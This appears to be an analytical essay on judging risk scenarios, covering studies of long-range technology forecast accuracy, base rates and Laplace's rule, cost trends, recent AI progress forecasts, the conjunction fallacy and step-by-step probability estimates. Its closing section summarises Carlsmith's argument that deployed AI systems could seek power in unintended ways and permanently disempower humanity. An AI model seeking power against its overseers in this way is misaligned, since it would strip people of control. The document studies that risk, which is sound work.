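| More than 20 | Left out as outliers | 36% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the range of forecast lengths each study covered. Fye's group found a sharp drop in accuracy between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones. Mullins's later study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it could hardly have detected the same drop. Accuracy could well fall during the first decade and then level off, in which case each study captured only part of the pattern.

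That can't be the whole explanation, because among forecasts of 11 to 20 years, 14% came true in one study and 33% in the other. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference either, since the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample came true 37% of the time. The choice of reports probably contributed, because Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's reports partly for their analytical rigour, while the earlier project drew on a wider range of sources.

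Even when the success rate stays level, long forecasts may be worse than short ones, because both studies used the 30% window, which allows more error at longer horizons and so makes guessing easier. By Mullins's own model, a random guesser would be right 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. A success rate of around 35% is therefore nearly three times the guesser's at ten years but hardly better at thirty. The model is crude, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the advantage over guessing would still shrink as the horizon grows.

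It is safest to assume that the further ahead a risk scenario is set, the more years off its date will be. A government could still use a thirty-year warning that came true nine years late, but a company planning its next fleet of drones could not.

### Computing against other technologies

The most consistent finding is that accuracy varied by subject. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field.

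According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight people with backgrounds in science and industry separately rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated. The panel disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

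Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, in which case they were hugely overconfident. He thinks it less likely that they meant only that each one had a good chance, because the book has a separate list of "less likely" innovations with roughly even odds. Either way, an assessor should not take an author's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

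Kott and Perconti, two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a policy book, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about vehicles, armour and weapons averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

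The overall score of 0.76, compared with Mullins's 35%, doesn't show that military forecasters are twice as good as others, because the two figures measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had demonstrated a working system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. They did not penalise forecasts when the technology arrived early and, as they acknowledge, did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. Someone deciding where to spend research money can reasonably use such a generous rule.

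The gap in accuracy between information technology and other technologies is more persuasive, because each study judged both groups by the same rule. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain the gap from their data. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing power had been rising and its cost falling for years, and both trends continued. Cheaper computing also let more people experiment with it, which helped sustain the trends.

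That may be right, but Albright proposed it after seeing which forecasts had succeeded. A fair test would be to list every field that had a steady trend in 1967 and check how the forecasts in those fields turned out. The computing forecasts may also have been easier to fulfil, because "pervasive business use of computers" can come true in more ways than human hibernation can.

Extrapolating computing trends does not guarantee accuracy either. Kurzweil did this, and outside graders gave his predictions low marks. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu blames a habit of rounding up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A forecaster who plotted the published figures would have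 seen roughly steady growth, with no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil expected.

These results are about what engineers managed to build. They give some support to the drone story's claim that navigation equipment will be cheap by 2032, but much less to its claims that a gang will attack a fleet or that a government will ban it.

### Missing baselines and untested causes

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser objects that none of these studies has a good baseline. A score of 80% is poor if informed people in 1967 already thought the spread of computers was obvious, but superb if they thought it far-fetched. Nobody seems to have polled them at the time. Comparisons between methods have the same problem, because forecasters may have used measured trends mainly for subjects that change slowly and have good records. The obvious baseline for those forecasts is a straight line through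 past data, which may be almost identical to the forecast.

A researcher can avoid part of the problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. Muehlhauser gives the example of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement. Tetlock asked whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random answer would be right a third of the time. One long-range study that Kott and Perconti cite is similarly simple. In 1981 its participants considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But chance is a weak baseline, since an informed person could probably have beaten it without any special method.

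His other objection is that nobody assigned these forecasters to a method at random, so the method may not explain the difference in accuracy. People with forty years of population records may tend to extrapolate them, while people asked about a technology that doesn't exist yet may tend to consult experts. Trend forecasts would then be more accurate even if the method added nothing, because they would concern easier questions. Using more trend data would therefore not necessarily make a risk scenario more accurate. To find out whether it would, a researcher would have to give the same questions to several groups, assign each group a method at random and wait at least ten years.

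Luu's comparison has the same weakness, more obviously. He concluded that accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. That seems sensible to me, but every futurist on his original list did badly, so he had to add the accurate ones from memory. Most of those were technology insiders, who may predict well because they understand the subject or because they help decide what their companies build.

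Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to try hard. He could find no sign that the people who wrote or funded the best-known long-range exercises had later checked them. Such records may therefore understate what careful forecasters could achieve. He says nobody should draw "major substantive conclusions" from Mullins's study, although he thinks its collection of forecasts could be useful to someone who graded it differently. I agree about the exact percentages, but I would give somewhat more weight to the finding that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other subjects, because it appeared in three collections scored by different rules.

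There appears to be no newer study of comparable size and range. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts of up to 25 years, but they were about geopolitics. Even research on trend extrapolation rarely tests its forecasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of that research, read 327 papers in full and kept only the 25 that described their methods and data clearly and had tested a forecast against data not used to make it. Grading old forecasts may soon take much less work, since *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* reports promising early results from automating the method that Arb Research used on the science fiction writers.

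The most recent large record covers only short-range forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, those about industry scored 75%, with half credit for partial hits, while those about geopolitics and about investment scored 38% each. The last two groups contain only four predictions each, so one more hit would have raised either figure by 25 points. The report says that its misses are more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The report also acknowledges that it would have scored well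 by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

### No test of conditions or adoption assumptions

None of these studies tested whether forecasts with explicit conditions are more accurate than others. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" on the grounds that they were few and could not be verified. Kott and Perconti deleted the conditions, so a forecast that a technology might arrive by 2020 if research went well became a forecast that it would arrive by 2020. This simplified grading but removed the information needed to compare conditional forecasts with unconditional ones.

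Assumptions about adoption are equally untested. Some of the forecasts concerned how common a technology would become, and the graders marked those right or wrong. But nobody recorded what each forecaster had assumed about who would buy or use a technology, so nobody could check whether realistic assumptions went with accurate forecasts. The closest evidence comes from TechCast, a project Kott and Perconti describe, which predicted when various technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported average errors of one to three years for forecasts ten years ahead. This suggests that adoption can sometimes be predicted, although the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

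For both features, the evidence comes from comparing individual cases, and whoever compares them can choose cases that suit their argument. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption. They argue that it depends on markets and politics, and that armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it, so a fair test of a technology forecast should consider only whether the technology works. This makes sense for planning research, but it makes their results a poor guide to risk. By their rule, a 1990s forecast of delivery drones would have been entirely true as soon as one company offered a delivery drone for sale, even if no shop ever bought it.

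## Starting from base rates and measured trends

The assessor now needs to give each claim on the list a rough probability that doesn't depend on how well the author tells the story. The assessor counts how often similar things have happened, then checks whether anything measurable is changing so fast that those past cases have become a poor guide. Many recent AI forecasts went wrong at the second step.

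### Counting cases with Laplace's rule

It is best to choose two or three reference classes and write down what belongs in each before counting, because anyone can adjust a class until it gives the answer they expected. A class can also be a poor match. For example, in the scenario where Bitcoin alone overheats the planet, Bitcoin's growth was projected from the adoption curves of household technologies, which people buy for quite different reasons.

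With few cases, the raw share can mislead. If something has happened in none of the past eight years, its raw base rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that it is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction in the 18th century. If an event happened in s of n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. The rule follows from assuming, before any counting, that every underlying frequency p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. One then averages over those frequencies, giving more weight to the ones that fit the record better (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

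∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the invented jamming records from the opening section, the rule raises the rate based on 60 episodes from 5% to 6.5% and the rate based on 10 episodes from 20% to 25%. The second rate rises more because the rule's two imaginary cases count for more beside 10 real ones than beside 60.

A scenario usually covers several years. If nothing has happened in n years, the same reasoning gives the chance of at least one event in the next m years as m/(n + m + 1). Take the forecast that jamming will bring down at least 100 delivery drones in one city on one day before 2033, which leaves six years. With some more invented records, the assessor might get:

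| Reference class | Cases with such an event | Raw share | Laplace's rule, for six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of drone delivery in cities | 0 of 8 | 0% | 40% |
| Six-year periods for other fleets that steer by satellite | 1 of 12 | 8% | 14% |
| Warnings of a mass attack on a new consumer technology, checked six years later | 3 of 30 | 10% | 13% |

The 40% mostly reflects how short the record is. Eight years without an incident are too few to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 10%, so the result still depends mostly on the starting assumption. The other two classes are looser matches but contain more cases, and they agree fairly well. A sensible starting point is therefore around 10–15%, and the forecaster's 10% needs no extra justification. An author who thought the fall of a fleet more likely than not would have to explain what makes drones so different.

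The rule also tends to overestimate the chance of catastrophes that have never happened, or haven't happened for a long time. At the start of 1997, 51 full calendar years had passed without anyone using a nuclear weapon in combat. The rule gives a 32% chance of such use in the next 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues report forecasts made in 1997 on almost exactly this question. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance at 11% on average, and other forecasters at 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, but one quiet period can't show which figure was best. The rule's figure is high partly because the rule starts by assuming that a year with a nuclear attack is as likely as a year without one, which hardly anyone believes.

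Forecasters also have to convert a base rate to the period the scenario covers, using the same compounding that turned a 3% monthly chance into about two in three over three years. A constant 20% chance every five years becomes 67% over 25 years. People tend to adjust too little. In the same study, most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than compounding implies.

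### Base rates against specialists over 25 years

The main part of that study tests whether people can improve on a base rate over a long period. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers compared specialists, who had worked on the subject professionally, with well-educated generalists.

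For comparison, the researchers also scored two mechanical forecasts. One said that nothing would ever change. The other gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change really occurred. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better):

| Subject | Cases that changed | No change | Flat base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
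| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone beat the flat base rate at this range, even though it was set using the actual number of changes, information the forecasters didn't have. Specialists on nuclear weapons beat it by a wide margin, giving an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering principles behind building a bomb are better understood than the politics of border changes.

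The study is small and has flaws, which the researchers acknowledge. Only fifteen of the forecasters were proliferation specialists. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer on a scale with 10-point steps, so 65% of answers were zero. The five nuclear changes came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists. The researchers had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

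Even so, the results support starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the case at hand. The adjustments can be simple. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of what the proliferation specialists knew, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it.

The base rate depended heavily on the choice of reference class. The researchers considered only countries with some plausible route to a bomb, which excluded places such as Iceland and Fiji. Had they included all 200 or so states in both years, the base rate would have been about 1.5% instead of 12%, and a reader worried about Pakistan would have started from a figure eight times too low.

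### When a measured driver is moving

Past cases are a good guide only while the conditions behind them stay roughly the same. The assessor should therefore look for a measured quantity that affects how likely or how large the event would be, and estimate how much it will change by the scenario's date.

For the drone forecast, an obvious driver is the number of drones. Suppose there were 1,000 in the first of the eight years, and the number doubled every year. The record would then cover 255,000 drone-years. If the doubling continues, the next six years will contain about 16 million, or 63 times as many, so eight years without a fall are hardly any evidence about them. Using drone-years instead of calendar years in Laplace's rule would give a 98% chance of a fall. That figure is little more than the rule's starting assumption, with almost no data to correct it, so it shouldn't be taken as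 a forecast. A fall also requires an attacker, and the number of gangs with jammers is not doubling every year.

Costs provide the best evidence that a measured trend can beat people's judgement. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

C = a × X⁻ᵇ

Here C is the cost per unit, X is cumulative production, and a and b are constants fitted to past data. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting. This means fitting a law to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

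Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such models with experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, generated forecasts from both laws using data from various past years, and checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre that one of the paper's authors belonged to. But none of the forecasts was for more than ten years ahead, and Meng, Way and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

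Both methods were too pessimistic about most of the technologies. Forecasts from outside that study were also too pessimistic about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together implied a battery pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. Historically, the price fell by 28% with each doubling of production, and production grew by 60% a year.

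That growth can't continue for long, since 26 years of it would multiply production about 200,000 times. Using Wright's law to predict costs therefore requires a forecast of how many units people will buy, so part of the uncertainty is now about adoption instead of cost. The paper's figure for 2050 is $27, which requires only about four more doublings of production. Those would take six years at the past rate, so the cost could still fall to $27 by 2050 if growth slowed a great deal.

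When a new technology has no trend to fit, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) recommends asking experts how complex the design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, because they can judge these more reliably than cost. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for technologies of the same type and uses that as the base rate. When researchers tried the method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs.

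### AI forecasts that were too slow

In the cost studies, trends were available and experts made too little use of them. Something similar happened with AI, on a larger scale. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

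Four of these questions concerned AI's results on tests. This is the probability that each group had given to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

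A single result that someone had given a 7% chance proves little, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss. They aren't independent tests, though, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four.

In the same tournament, both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, so an assessor can't conclude that forecasters always underestimate technological progress. Experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecasts were $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters.

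Over all 38 questions, the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. These comparisons cover all subjects together, so they don't show that a simple trend would have predicted the AI results.

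The tournament does little to show whose view of larger risks to trust. Experts thought AI much more dangerous in the long run than superforecasters did, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. On the questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they saw.

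More recent forecasts were too slow as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, assessed his own and other people's forecasts. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September that year. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

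Time horizons also rose faster than most people expected. The evaluation group METR estimates these horizons, which are the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on course.

The largest error concerned open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. By his account, it did so in September 2026, when it solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In November, as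 Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

Todd's scoring somewhat overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. He scored forecasts for December 2026 in October, which can introduce the early-scoring bias that Lehmann measured on Metaculus. For example, Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss. The bias can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, though.

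### Forecasts for 2025 that were mostly close

A survey with all its deadlines behind it gives a more favourable picture. The research group Epoch AI helped review the forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey about AI in 2025:

| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
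| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

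(Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one came with OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open.)

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly good. That seems fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but a little generous overall. The review originally reported an OSWorld result of 66.3%, and a later correction widened the gap between forecast and result to almost 13 points. The Cybench forecast was off by 20 points. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions had not extended the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

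These forecasters had advantages over those in the 2022 tournament. They looked one year ahead instead of three, and many had seen o3's results. They were also an unusual group, recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But that half was no more accurate on the survey than those who expected it later, so believing in fast progress probably didn't help. The shorter horizon and o3's results seem more important.

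Forecasts were less accurate where people had less to extrapolate from. Survey respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. It raised three, for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts had put the chances of these increases at 60%, 65% and 30% respectively. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50%" each time. Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are more relevant to risk scenarios than questions about benchmark scores are.

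Revenue did have a measured trend, but the forecasters still underestimated it by almost half. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months out of date. Many respondents also used growth rates that at most tripled revenue in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

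### Todd's two mistakes

Todd traces his early errors to two causes. The first was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued.

Suppose a quantity used to double every year and has lately started to quadruple. Two years from now it will be 4 times as large on the old trend and 16 times as large on the new one. If a forecaster isn't sure which trend will hold, giving both figures with a probability for each is more informative than giving a figure in between, such as 10, which neither trend predicts. Readers can then see that the forecast depends on whether the faster trend lasts.

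Researchers can check for a change of pace with a structural break test, which assesses whether two separate trends fit the data better than one by more than chance would explain. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applied this test to the cost of launching cargo into space. The result suggested that, for a given growth in cargo, costs began to fall faster around 2010. The paper then projected costs using cargo growth rates from the past 10, 15 and 30 years. At the middle rate, the cost falls from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 in 2040. A break test needs a fair amount of data from after the break, and in early 2025 the faster AI trend was only about a year old. Todd's uncertainty was therefore reasonable, although his handling of it hid the possibility that the faster trend would continue.

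Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On such a scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone thinking in percentage points would expect the same progress to raise a score from 10% to only 12%.

A test score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. Forecasters can get round this by using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. On this scale, going from 96% to 98% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, since one halves the failures and the other doubles the successes. To see how much the scale matters, take the FrontierMath scores for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 and continue the line to September 2026:

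| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (with o3) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. The log-odds line from 2% comes close, but the lines from o3's score are far too low on either scale. So using the right scale would not have been enough, and a line through two points depends heavily on the points chosen. All four lines use the score from the end of 2025, which Todd didn't have when he predicted 32%. He says that by then he had corrected both mistakes, and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

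### When a trend should outweigh a base rate

These cases suggest that an assessor should start from the base rate as long as the driver will stay within the range it covered in the past cases. If the driver will leave that range before the scenario's date, the trend should count for more, provided it has passed a hindcast over a period about as long as the forecast and there is evidence that changing the driver changes the predicted outcome. If the driver will leave its old range but either condition fails, neither method deserves much confidence, and the assessor should give a wide range of estimates.

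| Claim | Driver | Start from |
|---|---|---|
| A given country declares itself a nuclear power | None moving quickly | Base rate, adjusted for the country |
| Battery packs reach a certain price | Cumulative production, with a long record | Trend |
| AI reaches a certain benchmark score next year | Earlier scores on the same test | Trend, with one figure for each plausible pace |
| Machines remove a certain amount of carbon dioxide from the air | Capacity, with a very short record | Wide range |
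| AI solves a famous open problem | Benchmark scores, with no proven link to open problems | Wide range |

The last row is the most relevant to risk scenarios. In late 2024, the base rate for AI solving a famous open problem was zero, while scores on mathematics tests were rising quickly. Nobody had data on how the two were related. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was a reasonable guess, but it turned out wrong. Under this rule, he would have had no grounds for putting the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 as low as 7%, or for being nearly certain of one.

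The rule fits these cases partly because it was derived from them, so the fit doesn't test it. The assessor must still judge what counts as evidence of a link, but the rule gives definite advice about the drone story. To estimate the size of the fleets in 2032, the assessor should extend the sales figures, once a hindcast has shown that they can be extended that far. To estimate whether a gang will attack one, it is better to start from the count of past attacks, because although more drones may mean more tempting targets, there is no evidence that attacks increase with the number of targets.

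## Checking how a scenario's claims depend on one another

The assessor now has a rough probability for each claim and needs one for the scenario as a whole. The scenario can't be more probable than its least likely claim, and it is usually much less probable. Readers tend to mistakenly find a story more believable as its author adds detail. But an assessor who knows about this tendency can overcorrect and make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps.

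### Why detail is convincing

In the drone story, the gang jams the signal to cover a robbery. This motive makes the story more believable because it explains why anyone would jam the signal. But adding it can only lower the story's probability, since a gang might also jam the signal to extort money or get a rival in trouble. For any two events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In its best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Training helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses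 still made the error on a similar test.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments with forecasts that resemble risk scenarios. In 1982, they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. They then questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. Another group gave a 0.47% chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, more than three times as high.

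Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read the shorter statement as "a suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance that both happen. Suppose an invasion had a 1% chance, and relations would then break down 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%, but someone who has just thought of the 40% may settle on a higher figure.

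The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who were asked only about diplomatic relations hadn't thought of Poland, and 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for judging probability.

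Tetlock found a related problem in scenario exercises, in which experts imagine in detail several ways events could unfold. According to Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially to experts and especially if it involved change. The probabilities people gave to alternative scenarios could add up to well over 100%, and more detail made this worse. Open-minded thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. Limited evidence also suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, which fits the low success rate of scenario methods in Mullins's sample.

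An assessor can check whether a scenario's probabilities are consistent by asking the author for the probability of each alternative, including the one in which nothing happens. Suppose the author gives a 30% chance that jamming will cause the first fall of a drone fleet, 30% that a faulty software update will, 25% that a solar storm will, and 40% that no fleet will fall. These add up to 125%, so at least one is too high.

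### Multiplying the steps

The probability that every step in a story happens is:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has six steps, and each has a 0.8 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

The answer changes if 0.8 is the chance of each step considered on its own, because steps often share a cause. Suppose that a government is equally likely to be lenient or strict with drone companies, and that all six steps are more likely under a lenient one:

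| | Lenient government | Strict government | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each step | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Chance of all six | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The chance that all six steps happen rises from 0.26 to 0.41, although each step still has an overall chance of 0.8. If five steps have already happened, the government is probably lenient, so the sixth has a chance of about 0.91. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the chance of all six would be 0.8. Dependence can also lower the total. For example, the spread of drones may lead regulators to demand a second navigation system, which makes a later step less likely.

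A fleet is more likely to be brought down if there are several ways it could happen. If jamming, a faulty update and a solar storm each have an independent 0.26 chance of bringing one down, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 0.59. Routes that share a step add less. If all three require large fleets, which have a 0.8 chance of existing, and each route's overall chance is still 0.26, the total is about 0.55.

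The assessor therefore has to decide whether to estimate the probability of this story or of the harm it describes. An engineer choosing whether to protect drones against jamming needs only the probability of harm through jamming, while a government deciding whether to license large fleets needs the probability of harm by any route.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the fear that humans will permanently lose control to AI. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline:

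| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
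| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's fourth figure, 65% for large failures, depends on the second and third premises being true. He thought such failures became much more likely in that case, because companies would then probably be building systems that were both dangerous and tempting to use. Without those premises, 65% would have been far too high by his own reasoning.

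He also checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he admitted, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He treated his result as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

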